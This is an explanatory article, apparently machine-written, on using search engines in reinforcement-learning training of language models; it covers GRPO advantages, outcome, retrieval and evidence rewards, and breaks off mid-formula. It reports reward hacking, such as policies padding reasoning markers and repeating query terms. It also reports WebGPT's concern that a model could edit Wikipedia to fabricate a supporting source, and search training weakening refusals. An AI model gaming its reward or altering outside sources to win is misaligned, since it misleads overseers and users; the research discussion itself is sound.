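# Live search as a reward signal in language model training, and the risks of rewards that depend on outside systems

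## How a search engine enters the training loop

A language model's built-in knowledge is limited to its training text, so developers commonly connect it to a search engine. Since 2021 they have also included search engines in the training process. The model writes queries, reads the results and answers a question. A program or a second model scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This general method of learning by trial and error from a numerical score is called reinforcement learning.

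When researchers apply this method to mathematics, they control everything the score depends on: the problem, a stored answer, and a few lines of code that check the model's answer against the stored one. Adding a search engine introduces a system that someone else may run. Its index changes from week to week and contains false pages as well as true ones, and the engine sometimes fails. How much any of this can affect the score depends on the role of search in training.

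### Policy, rollout and reward

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, describe two older ways of getting a model to search. Developers could write a prompt that told the model to search, draft an answer, criticise the draft and search again, or they could fine-tune the model on recorded examples of good searching. Both methods tie the model to behaviour that somebody has already written down. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score attempts, so the model may find queries that nobody would have thought to demonstrate.

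The *policy* is the language model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing its next output based on everything in its context. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, including all searches, their results and the final answer. The *reward* is a number assigned to each rollout, and training adjusts the policy to increase it.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model searches during a training rollout. The model generates text until it completes a search query. It then pauses while a retriever finds the best-matching passages and the software adds them to the model's context. Alternating between generation and search matters most for questions that need several linked facts. To find the birthplace of a film's director, for example, the model must read the result of its first search to learn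 who the director was before it can write the second query. The rollout ends when the model gives an answer or reaches a limit, which in these experiments was 10 turns or 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The whole rollout then receives a single reward between 0 and 1, with no separate scores for intermediate steps.

The rollout includes the pasted passages, which the policy did not write. Trainers therefore mask those tokens, leaving them out of the calculation that updates the model. Jayadas and colleagues point out that, without the mask, training would push the policy to predict those passages.

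### How rewards become an update

A single reward means little by itself. Half marks may be the best the policy has ever managed on a hard question and a poor result on an easy one. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), deals with this by training a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. The critic is often as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, does without it. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same task and measures each against the others. The result is the *advantage*:

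Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of all the rewards in the group.

Suppose the policy produces eight rollouts for one question, and three end in the correct answer. The correct rollouts get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about −0.77. The update makes the tokens of the correct rollouts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. To limit the size of the change, clipping removes the incentive to change an output's probability by more than a set fraction in one update (20 per cent in the runs of Jayadas and colleagues), and a penalty term keeps the policy close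 to the model it started from.

Implementations differ slightly. The figures above use the population standard deviation, as does *PearlVLA* (2026), a paper on robot control that uses the same formula. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation would give +1.21 and −0.72. Some researchers don't divide by the standard deviation, which leaves +0.625 and −0.375.

When the reward depends only on the outcome, every token that the policy wrote in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a wasted query in a correct rollout gets the same +1.29 as the query that found the answer. When all eight rewards in a group are equal, whether the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about that question. Because each advantage is computed relative to the group, a single scoring error changes all of them. If the scorer wrongly gives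 0 to one of the three correct rollouts, the two remaining correct ones rise to +1.73, while the misjudged rollout falls from +1.29 to −0.58, and training pushes the policy away from a correct rollout.

### Four jobs for the search engine

In the most common arrangement, search only supplies text for the policy to read. The reward comes from comparing the policy's final answer with stored reference answers. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the simplest form of this outcome reward, giving 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else.

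Search can also be the source of the score. In *DeepRetrieval*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite a user's query. Their system sent the rewritten query to PubMed, the medical literature database, and computed the reward from the share of known relevant papers among the results, plus a term for correct formatting. This is a retrieval reward, and the model never needs to read the search results.

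No answer key can list every acceptable long answer, such as a biography or an explanation. Search can instead supply *evidence for a verifier*, the program or model that turns an answer and its evidence into a reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, had one language model split each answer into separate claims, searched Google for evidence on them, and had the model judge whether the evidence supported them. The search happens after the policy has finished writing, and the resulting score is an evidence-checked reward.

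Finally, search can be *a rewarded action*. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) opened training with a short stage on 350 questions in which a rollout earned 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for correct formatting, whatever its answer. This stage was meant to get the model used to calling the tool. The next stage replaced the tool-use bonus with a reward for the answer. A single training run can therefore use search in more than one way.

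### Writing the outside system into the reward

A little notation makes the differences exact. Write the reward as

r = R(x, y, w)

where x is the task together with any answer key, y is the rollout, and w is the state of the outside system at the moment of scoring: what its index contains, how it ranks pages, and whether it responds at all. The rollout has an outside dependence of its own, because the policy's later words depend on what earlier searches returned. Jin and colleagues make this explicit by writing the rollout as a sample from the policy and the search engine together. Call the state of the search system during the rollout w₀.

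| Job of the search engine | What the reward computes | Does w appear in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading matter | match between the answer in y and the key in x | No. w₀ acts only through what the model read |
| Source of the score | quality of the results that the query in y brings back under w | Yes, directly |
| Evidence for a verifier | support for the answer in y, given evidence found under w | Yes, directly |
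| Act that earns payment | whether y contains a search | No. w₀ can only influence whether the model searches again |

Scoring a stored rollout again a month later will produce the same outcome reward or tool-use bonus. A retrieval reward or an evidence-checked reward may change, even though the model and its answer have not, because a page may have disappeared or the search engine may rank its results differently.

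Problems with the search service can still affect an outcome reward indirectly. If the service returns nothing useful, the policy may guess wrong and get a negative advantage for the rollout, even though its queries were sensible. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), a study of roughly 100 training runs, found that the model can also earn the reward by guessing from memory when the document collection lacks the passages a question needs. In both cases the answer is graded correctly, but the policy learns the wrong lesson about searching.

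GRPO compares the rewards of rollouts within a group, which makes sense if the rollouts differ only in what the policy did. But when eight rollouts query a changing service at slightly different times, some of the spread in their rewards may come from the service, and the formula can't separate that part from the rest.

### Live search and frozen corpora

All this assumes that w can change, as it can with *live search*, where the policy or the scorer queries a service whose contents and ranking may shift during training, such as a commercial web search engine accessed through a programming interface (an API). With a *frozen corpus*, the trainer holds a fixed set of documents and a local index over them, so the same query always returns the same results. The term w is then constant, and even a retrieval reward is repeatable. *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses the usual local set-up, in which an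 embedding model called E5 turns each passage and query into a list of numbers, and an index built with the FAISS software library returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's.

Descriptions of these systems often fail to distinguish live search from retrieval over a stored collection. Jin and colleagues write of "real-time search engine interactions", but the engine in their experiments was a local retriever over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Song and colleagues also trained on a local index, which held 29 million passages from a 2019 copy, and used Google in only one of their tests. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) offers the model "a search engine" in its prompt, but this too is a fixed local retriever. The papers disclose these details in their experimental sections, but a reader who relies on the titles will overestimate how much evidence there is about training against the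 open web.

Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearcher*, made the same observation about *Search-R1*, *R1-Searcher* and a third system, *ReSearch*. They objected that using a fixed corpus assumes it already contains all the necessary information. They trained their own system with live web search and scored its short answers against a key. The software stored results and reused them when an identical query came up again within a set period, such as seven days, so not every search call was live.

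Cost and speed explain much of the preference for local copies. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), which presents a search agent for questions that involve images, trained the same model once against a local Wikipedia corpus and once against live Google results. The live version was 1.88 per cent ahead in average accuracy but ran about 13 times slower. Both runs made only a single pass through the training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about longer runs. Other papers seek a compromise between local and live search. *LiteResearcher* (2026) argues that the noise and instability of the real web hold back this kind of training, and uses an isolated imitation of the web instead. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) trains on a snapshot of the web called ClueWeb22 and switches to live search only after training.

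Freezing the corpus prevents changes in content and ranking, but the service that searches it can still fail. Jayadas and colleagues found that an exact index over their Wikipedia copy timed out under the load of training, so they replaced it with a compressed index that found 96 to 99 per cent of the same passages.

### From human raters to automatic scores

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), the first well-known system of this kind, did use the live web. It gave versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only browser connected to Microsoft's Bing. The model could search, follow links, scroll, and quote passages as references in its answer. It first learned to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. People then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which predicted which answer a person would prefer. That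 prediction served as the reward in reinforcement learning, which helped only modestly. Raters preferred the resulting model to the purely imitative one 58 per cent of the time. Generating 64 answers and keeping the one the reward model ranked highest did better, at 68 per cent, and the headline results came from that method, without reinforcement learning.

The reward model sees the question, the answer and the quoted references, so the web affects the score only through what the policy chose to quote. Nakano and colleagues noted that such a reward encourages a model to pick references that look convincing to raters, whether or not they represent the evidence fairly. They also considered the more troubling possibility that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. If it stumbled on that trick, reinforcement learning would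 probably strengthen it. The outside state, which already changes on its own, would then also be something the policy could alter to its own benefit. Nakano and colleagues rated the risk from their own system as very low, because it could only send queries and follow existing links, but they argued that the burden of proving safety should grow with a model's capability, even during training.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a similar system built at DeepMind. It passed the user's question to Google unchanged, and the model gave an answer with a verbatim quotation from one of the pages found. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, and chose between pairs of answers. The reward model trained on their choices received the selected quotation but not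 the rest of the page. The best versions gave plausible and supported answers to 80 per cent of a filtered set of factual questions and 67 per cent of a set that required explanations. Truthfulness did not improve on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. GopherCite treated whatever pages Google returned as reliable, and a false quotation can support a false answer. Any later reward that counts a web page as proof has the same weakness.

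Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and the systems of 2025 mostly did without them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had shown that simple automatic checks of the final answer could produce long and effective reasoning. In March 2025 *Search-R1*, *R1-Searcher* and *DeepRetrieval* applied automatic rewards to search, each using search differently. A month later *DeepResearcher* trained on the live web, with rewards based on an answer key, and that summer Chen and colleagues based rewards on automatic fact-checking. By December the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) described training on whole research reports, which an automatic judge scored against criteria written in advance. The basic method has also become cheap. In 2026 Jayadas and colleagues trained a model of only 0.8 billion parameters for about $120 to $140 of rented computing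 per full run, and raised its average rate of exactly correct answers across seven question sets from 9.2 to 35.2 per cent.

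## Rewarding the final answer while the model searches

The simplest way to train a model that searches is to reward only its final answer, not its searches. *Search-R1*, by Jin and colleagues, took this approach, and many later researchers have either copied its settings or used it as a baseline.

### One rollout in *Search-R1*

Every rollout starts from the same short prompt. It tells the policy to reason between one pair of markers each time it receives new information, write a query between a second pair if it lacks some knowledge, and put its final answer between a third pair, without explanation. The policy may search any number of times. Jin and colleagues left out advice on how to solve the problem because they wanted to see what the policy would learn from the reward alone.

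The policy then alternates between writing and searching. After each query, the software inserts the three best-matching passages from the local Wikipedia index. If the policy stops without completing a query or an answer, the software inserts a message saying that the last action was wrong and needs rethinking. Each pass uses one action from a fixed budget, and the rollout ends when the policy answers or the budget runs out.

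The exact-match score is the whole reward, with no bonus for good formatting and no second model judging the answer. Jin and colleagues avoided a learned judge partly because of the extra computation it requires and partly because large-scale training is sensitive to the exact form of such rewards.

One search adds three passages of about 100 words each, so a rollout can easily hold more pasted text than text of the policy's own. This is why the loss mask matters. Each token t carries a switch I(t), equal to 1 if the policy wrote the token and 0 if the software pasted it in, and training averages only over the policy's own tokens:

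loss = Σ I(t) · ℓ(t) / Σ I(t)

where ℓ(t) is the token's contribution to the update. When Jin and colleagues removed the mask from their best run, average accuracy fell from 43.1 to 34.3 per cent.

### What the policy learns to do

The models were two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight family from Alibaba. The training questions came from Natural Questions, where most answers are single facts, and HotpotQA, where answers require combining facts from several articles. The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers on those two sets and five others. For the two reinforcement learning methods, it shows the better result from two starting points, a raw pretrained model and one already tuned to follow instructions.

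| Method | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 18.1% | 13.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6% | 22.9% |
| One round of retrieval, then an answer | 30.4% | 27.0% |
| *Search-R1* | 43.1% | 32.5% |

The model without search was trained on the same questions, so the 15.5-point gap at the larger model size is a fair estimate of how much the search tool improved the score.

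In the run with the 7-billion-parameter model, rollouts got shorter over the first 100 updates as the policy dropped filler words, and the reward rose only slightly. After that, the policy searched more often, the search results added to its rollouts made them longer, and the reward climbed.

An answer reward doesn't always lead to more searching, though, and the training algorithm makes a large difference. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with three algorithms and kept the rest of the *Search-R1* set-up fixed. The PPO model made 1.97 searches per question with 42.2 per cent accuracy, the GRPO model 1.44 with 43.3 per cent, and a model trained with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, 1.35 with 43.7 per cent. On single-fact questions the PPO model still searched about twice and the REINFORCE model about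 once, and both got 52.0 per cent right. The PPO model's second search on these questions looks like a habit that nothing in the reward discouraged.

Xu and colleagues also found that dropping the instruction to reason before every action raised average accuracy from 40.3 to 42.2 per cent at 7 billion parameters, and from 28.9 to 29.7 per cent at 3 billion. With the instruction in place, one run collapsed after the policy began producing more and more reasoning markers. In the ten updates before the collapse, the number of markers correlated with the reward at 0.43, compared with about zero in a stable run. The policy had apparently learned to add markers because they happened to coincide with higher rewards.

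A policy also has to search occasionally at the start of training, or there are no successful searches to reinforce. A follow-up paper, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), reports one set of runs that started from a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for reasoning. The model was poor at following the search format, so it rarely managed to search early in training. PPO eventually brought it to 34.4 per cent, compared with 43.4 per cent for the general-purpose model, and GRPO training collapsed at 10.0 per cent.

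A small reward for correct formatting eases this problem for base models. It raised the 3-billion-parameter base model's score from 30.3 to 38.9 per cent under PPO. Models of that size that already follow instructions gained little, and some scored lower.

### Training with a poor search engine

Since the reward doesn't score the searches themselves, the policy learns about searching only from whether its searches lead to right answers, which depends on the engine. Jin and colleagues tested this in the follow-up study by training the 7-billion-parameter model with four engines over the same copy of Wikipedia. One returned random passages, and another, BM25, ranked passages by the words they share with the query. The other two used the E5 embedding model, one with a fast approximate index and the other with an exact index.

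| Engine in training and testing | Correct answers | Searching during training |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 24.1% | soon stops |
| BM25 | 35.2% | keeps increasing |
| E5, approximate index | 37.9% | moderate |
| E5, exact index | 43.0% | moderate |

An outcome reward favours searching only if a search makes a right answer more likely. Random passages don't, and they clutter the context, so rollouts that skip the search do at least as well and the policy learns to stop searching. BM25 often misses on the first attempt but may succeed after a rewording, so the reward favours repeated searches. Both policies adapted sensibly to the engine they had. However, if a good engine is broken for part of a run, the policy could also learn to stop searching.

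Jin and colleagues tested each policy with the engine it had trained with, so the accuracy figures combine the engine's effect on training with its effect at test time. When they swapped engines at test time, much of the gap closed. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 hard multi-step questions, the policy trained with BM25 and the policy trained with the exact E5 index both scored 42.4 per cent when using the E5 index. With Google, the BM25 policy scored 49.6 per cent and the E5 policy 56.0 per cent. So training with a mediocre engine does modest harm to the skill a policy learns. The swap did not include the policy trained on random passages, which had stopped searching and presumably would have gained nothing from a better engine.

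### Searched, remembered and guessed answers

The run with random passages also shows how much reward a policy can collect without finding anything. From memory or guesswork alone, the policy correctly answered 24.1 per cent of all questions and 49.4 per cent of those in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions.

An outcome reward depends on the rollout only through its final answer. Write a(y) for the answer at the end of rollout y, and the reward is

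r = match(a(y), x)

where x includes the answer key. Any two rollouts that end in the same answer therefore earn the same reward. Suppose four rollouts in a group of eight give the right name. One found it in a passage, another searched in vain and then recalled it, a third never searched, and the last picked one of two likely candidates. All four get 1 and the same positive advantage, so training strengthens the guess as much as the search. If all eight rollouts are right, the policy gets no signal about which route was the better one.

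In *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a 3-billion-parameter model could answer 14 per cent of Natural Questions without searching. When it was only prompted to use the search tool, it searched 2.2 times per question. After training with an answer reward, it searched 3.3 times, even though the paper's version of *Search-R1* included a bonus for answering directly.

It is harder to measure how often the model ignored what it found. Cheng and colleagues took questions that the model had searched for and answered correctly, replaced the crucial fact in the retrieved text with a different one, and checked whether the answer changed. After *Search-R1* training, the model kept its old answer in only 4.9 per cent of cases, so by this test nearly all the answers rested on the retrieved text. Human readers applied a stricter standard and judged that the evidence supported 84.2 per cent of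 correct searched answers, even for Cheng and colleagues' own improved model.

The improvement was a reward that separates these cases. Two small predictors read the model's internal state. One estimates n, how much the current policy needs a search for this question. The other estimates d, how likely the answer would be to change if the retrieved passages disappeared. A correct answer then earns

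- 1 + λ·d·n after searching, minus a small cost if the policy searched more than once
- 1 + α·(1 − n) without searching

where λ and α set the size of the bonuses. Wrong answers always earn less than correct ones. On Natural Questions the 3-billion model trained this way made 2.1 searches per question and got 45.3 per cent right, against 35.2 per cent for *Search-R1*. Its lead in accuracy over the best rival methods was within the margin of error.

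The predictors need regular refitting because training changes the policy they describe. Cheng and colleagues refitted them every 25 updates. After 150 updates without refitting, the predictor of search need did no better than chance. The method also still relies on an answer key, and the experiments used only a static copy of Wikipedia.

### Exact match and partial credit

Exact match pays nothing for a near miss. It strips capitals, punctuation and articles and then requires the same words as the key. The usual alternative is token F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the key, and R the share of the key's words that appear in the answer, then

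F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the correct answer is "Lake Superior". The answer "Lake Superior, Canada" has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 reward is 0.8, whereas exact match would give it 0. But the wrong answer "Lake Michigan" still gets 0.5, because it shares the word "Lake".

Jayadas and colleagues compared three rewards on a 0.8-billion-parameter model: exact match, plain F1, and F1 with a floor. The floor gives a reward of 0.1 to a well-formed answer that shares no word with the key. It comes from *ReSearch* (2025), a system from the same month as *Search-R1*, trained with GRPO and without demonstrations of reasoning. Jayadas and colleagues ran each reward with three random seeds, which set the order of the questions and the sampling of rollouts. The table shows the best average across the seven test sets within the first 180 updates. The average before training was 9.2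 per cent.

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1% | 26.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% |
| F1 | 31.3% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 30.5% |
| F1 with floor | 32.2% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 30.7% |

The exact-match reward did worst at all three seeds, even though the table reports exact-match scores. If the choice of reward made no difference, a reward named in advance would come last all three times with probability 1/27, or about 0.04. The probability that any one of the three rewards would do so is 1/9, which makes the result less striking. Jayadas and colleagues also picked each run's best checkpoint using the same questions on which they report results. With more training, the ranking changed. In the one full-length run, exact match reached 31.8 per cent and overtook F1 with the floor, which reached 30.9. Exact match may improve more slowly at first without ending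 up worse.

The likely reason is how GRPO compares rollouts. Early in training, about 4.6 per cent of rollouts were exactly right. If all questions were equally hard, a group of five would contain no right answer with probability 0.954⁵, or about 79 per cent. Under exact match, the rewards in such a group are tied, so the policy gets no training signal from it. Real questions differ in difficulty, which makes the share of these groups even higher. F1 can rank wrong answers by their overlap with the key, so fewer groups are tied. Jayadas and colleagues favour this explanation but did not record how many groups were tied.

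The models trained on exact match scored lower mostly because they failed to finish. On the multi-step test sets, 22.8 per cent of their rollouts ended without an answer, against 12.7 per cent for F1 and 5.0 per cent for F1 with the floor. Among finished rollouts with two searches, exact match had the highest accuracy. Exact match gives 0 both for a wrong answer and for hitting the length limit, so it does little to encourage the model to stop searching and answer, whereas F1 often gives some reward for finishing. In the full-length run, the F1 model cut its searches from 6.6 to 3.4 per question, while the exact-match model ended at 6.2. In *Search-R1*, by contrast, the number of searches grew. Part of the F1 model's decline may come from the starting model's own habits, which nobody tested separately.

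Xu and colleagues got the opposite ranking with larger models. At 7 billion parameters, training on F1 gave 39.1 per cent exactly correct answers and training on exact match gave 42.2. The F1 model also scored lower on F1 itself. Its accuracy on the questions it answered held steady, but it increasingly gave no answer at all. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the reward being no lower for a missing answer than for a wrong one. That is equally true of exact match, so it can't explain why F1 did worse. Still, subtracting 0.1 from the reward for a missing answer and 0.1 for a rollout without a search raised the F1 model to 42.9 per cent exactly correct answers.

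The plain F1 reward of Jayadas and colleagues had no such protection, yet their model kept answering. They also point out that the *R1-Searcher* team found F1 better than exact match at 7 billion parameters, so model size alone doesn't explain the different results. The two studies differ in algorithm (PPO and GRPO), model generation and training questions, and nobody has yet isolated what makes a model stop answering.

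A higher training score doesn't show that a reward is better. In the full-length runs, F1 with the floor reached the highest reward of the three but the lowest peak rate of exact matches in training, because the floor also rewards well-formed wrong answers.

### Credit for individual searches

Partial credit still depends only on the words of the answer, so two rollouts can both earn 0 even if one found half the evidence. In *PiCA*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026) stress the opposite error, in which a correct final answer also rewards the redundant queries and wrong intermediate conclusions that came before it.

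An obvious fix is to give the model a partial reward for finding the right passage. In their follow-up study, Jin and colleagues added 0.1 to the reward when the final answer was wrong but the retrieved text contained the right one. Under PPO, accuracy fell from 38.9 to 34.0 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 43.4 to 41.9 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model. Under GRPO, it barely changed for the smaller model and fell by a point for the larger. They concluded that the model already learns to write good queries from the outcome reward.

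*Beyond Outcome Rewards*, from October 2026, reopens the question by looking at where the credit goes. The experiments use 14,000 questions built from Wikipedia, each with a record of its sub-questions and the passages that answer them. One question asks which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch of 1171–1174 belonged to. It has three parts: who the monarch was, who the father was, and which dynasty that was. A search that turns up passages for the first and last parts has a coverage of 2/3. Each search earns only what it adds to the best coverage so far:

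eₜ = max(0, cₜ − best earlier c)

so finding the same passage twice earns nothing the second time.

This credit can enter the update in two ways. The trainer can add it to the reward for the whole rollout, which affects every token the policy wrote. Or the trainer can leave the outcome advantage unchanged and give extra credit only to the tokens of the query that found the evidence. In the second case, the trainer compares each search with the searches at the same step in the other rollouts, so a query that finds less than average can lose credit even in a rollout that ends well.

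With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, rewarding the answer alone gave an average F1 of 51.25 on a 0–100 scale. Adding coverage to the whole rollout's reward gave 52.64, and local credit gave 54.34. As a control, the researchers shuffled the local credits among rollouts of the same question, so that credit earned by one query went to another, and the score dropped to 52.22. About two-thirds of local credit's gain over rewarding the answer alone therefore depends on crediting the right search.

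Tied groups, whose answers all scored the same, explain less of the benefit than one might expect. Giving local credit only to these groups produced an F1 of 52.07, while giving it only to the other groups produced 54.02, nearly the full effect. The credit seems to help mainly by separating good queries from bad ones within groups whose answers the outcome reward could already rank.

On 1,200 separate questions, average coverage rose from 27.5 to 32.0 per cent with almost no extra searching. The policy had learned to find more evidence, but there was little sign that it used the evidence better, because answers at a given level of coverage were no more accurate than before.

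The whole-rollout bonus helped in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* but mostly hurt in Jin and colleagues' experiments, so where the credit goes can't be the only reason their results differ. The models, questions and bonus rules also differ. The seven test sets guided some of the development decisions in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, which may have inflated its scores. Its coverage signal requires a list of the passages that hold the evidence, which is practical for a frozen corpus but hardly possible for the open web.

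*PiCA* avoids that list during policy training by using a second model. This model, itself trained on about 60,000 labelled rollouts, estimates after each step t the probability f(t) that the rollout will end in a correct answer. The step then earns

rₜ = log f(t) − log f(t − 1)

The middle terms cancel over a whole rollout, leaving log f(T) − log f(0), where T is the last step. Padding a rollout with extra steps therefore does not raise the total if the estimates are sound. Liu and colleagues also penalise steps from the third onward to guard against reward hacking, evidently because they did not want to rely on the cancellation alone. Their 3-billion-parameter model reached 39.6 per cent, compared with 32.5 per cent for *Search-R1*. Step credit may account for only part of the difference, because their outcome reward also used F1 and a formatting term.

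### Search training and refusals

Training on question answering can also change behaviour that the questions don't test. Developers usually train a chat model to refuse harmful requests before they train it to search. The search questions are harmless, so the reward doesn't depend on whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Only the penalty for drifting from the starting model helps preserve those refusals.

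Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, gave Qwen2.5 models sets of harmful requests and had another language model judge the replies. On one set of 313 plain requests, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful replies 14.3 per cent of the time without search, 27.3 per cent with a search tool, and 36.3 per cent after PPO training with the *Search-R1* reward. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 31.3, 52.7 and 63.5 per cent. In both models, adding search raised the rate more than the training did. But a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on the same reward gave harmful replies 20.0 per cent of the time, less often than the untrained model with search.

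Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, tested a wider range of setups, with Qwen and Llama models from 3 to 32 billion parameters, PPO and GRPO, and local and web search. On ordinary harmful requests, the trained models refused about as often as before, roughly 92 per cent of the time for Qwen and 97 per cent for Llama. But under a diagnostic condition designed to test how robust the refusals were, search training lowered refusal scores by up to 23.8 per cent, the safety of whole replies by up to 31.8 per cent, and the safety of search queries by up to 69.6 per cent. GRPO did more harm than PPO, the reverse of what Zhan and colleagues' figures suggest. Yang and colleagues ran each of their 16 configurations only once, so the comparison between algorithms is less certain than the overall decline, which appeared across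 model families and sizes.

Over 200 updates, accuracy rose while query safety fell. The researchers' explanation is that the answer reward favours queries that closely mirror the user's request. Such queries work well for trivia but badly for requests the model should deflect.

Both teams found a remedy that roughly preserved question-answering accuracy. Zhan and colleagues added about 12,000 harmful requests to the training data and rewarded replies that were both safe and helpful. They also gave a small reward or penalty for each query. On the 313 requests, the share of harmful replies fell from 36.3 to 0.2 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 63.5 to 15.0 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model. Blocking unsafe queries in the 7-billion-parameter model trained without this reward left the share at 31.1 per cent. The same judge model supplied both the training reward and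 the test scores, so some of the improvement may reflect that judge's standards.

Yang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the model's internal state at the start of a query resembled the state associated with harmful queries. This restored query safety to its earlier level without using harmful examples in training, and added about 0.3 per cent to the computing needed for each update. They tested the penalty only against the diagnostic condition that had revealed the problem, and have not shown that it withstands an attacker who knows about it.

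## Rewarding what the search engine returns

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* adds credit for finding evidence to a reward for the answer. *DeepRetrieval* has no answer to reward, so its score depends directly on the documents the search engine returns.

### How *DeepRetrieval* scores a query

The main experiment concerns systematic reviews, which try to gather every study on a medical question. Each training example describes a question by its patients, treatment, comparison and outcome, and lists the papers that a published review of that question cited. Those papers count as relevant and all others as irrelevant. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reasons briefly, then writes a query that joins terms with AND and OR. The software sends it to the live PubMed service and measures recall:

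recall = relevant papers in the first 3,000 results / all relevant papers

A parallel experiment does the same with ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of medical trials. With the formatting term, the full reward is

r = r_retrieval + r_format

For literature search, r_retrieval rises in steps:

| Recall | Retrieval reward |
|---|---|
| 70% or more | 5.0 |
| 50% to under 70% | 4.0 |
| 40% to under 50% | 3.0 |
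| 30% to under 40% | 1.0 |
| 10% to under 30% | 0.5 |
| 5% to under 10% | 0.1 |
| under 5% | −3.5 |

The largest increase in reward, 3.6 points, comes from reaching 5 per cent, which gives a weak model a strong incentive to find something. The reward is flat above 70 per cent, so the policy gains nothing by finding the last papers, although a reviewer would want them.

Jiang and colleagues trained their model with PPO, which raised its average recall on the test questions from 6.59 to 65.07 per cent on PubMed and from 6.09 to 63.18 per cent on ClinicalTrials.gov. The previous best, a larger model called LEADS, had reached 24.68 and 32.11 per cent. LEADS learned by imitating example queries, some written by GPT-4o, that had not been chosen for their recall in the first 3,000 results. Part of the gap therefore comes from training the new model on the same measure used to test it.

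A version that wrote its query without reasoning first reached recall of only 51.90 and 53.31 per cent. Long queries had earned rewards early in its training, and it kept lengthening them. By update 600 it was repeating "ovarian atrophy" many times in one query. A round of testing took about 10.5 hours instead of one hour, and Jiang and colleagues stopped the run early. Its final recall might have been higher with more training.

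### The price of a broad query

Recall measures how many of the relevant papers a query finds, regardless of how many irrelevant ones it also returns. Suppose a review cites 20 papers and the policy tries three queries. The narrow query returns 60 papers, 12 of them relevant. The medium one returns 200, with 14 relevant, and the broad one returns 2,800, with 15 relevant.

| Query | Recall | Precision | *DeepRetrieval* reward | Recall in first 200 |
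|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.60 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 7% | 5.0 | 0.70 |
| Broad | 0.75 | 0.5% | 5.0 | about 0.05 |

Precision is the share of results that are relevant. The broad query finds one more relevant paper than the medium one and adds 2,600 papers to read, yet both earn a reward of 5.0. The last column assumes that the broad query's relevant papers are spread evenly through its results. With a cut-off at 200 results, the policy would learn to avoid such a query.

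The reward doesn't penalize a broad query unless it matches more papers than the 3,000-paper cut-off. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, a review of the drug desmopressin cited 27 papers. A query that joined the four parts of the question with OR found none of them, presumably because it matched far more than 3,000 papers and the relevant ones came too late in the list. A narrower query by Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 20. A policy trained on this reward should therefore learn to write queries that match close to 3,000 papers but no more, and how broad those queries can be depends on how many papers PubMed holds at the time. The published results give recall but not the number of papers returned, so they don't show how broad the trained policy's queries became.

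A reward that favours recall suits searching for systematic reviews better than most other search tasks. In *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025), the expert-written queries for one collection had a recall of 72 per cent and a precision of 3.4 per cent, or about 29 papers to screen for each relevant one. Reviewers accept that workload because a missed study can undermine the review. A chatbot that reads the first five results needs a quite different reward.

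### Adding precision to the reward

Wang, Scells and colleagues (2026), in *AutoBool*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model for the same task, also against PubMed, with a reward that includes precision. If r is recall and p is precision, the main part is

F = M · [r + r^α · log₁₀₁(1 + 100p)]

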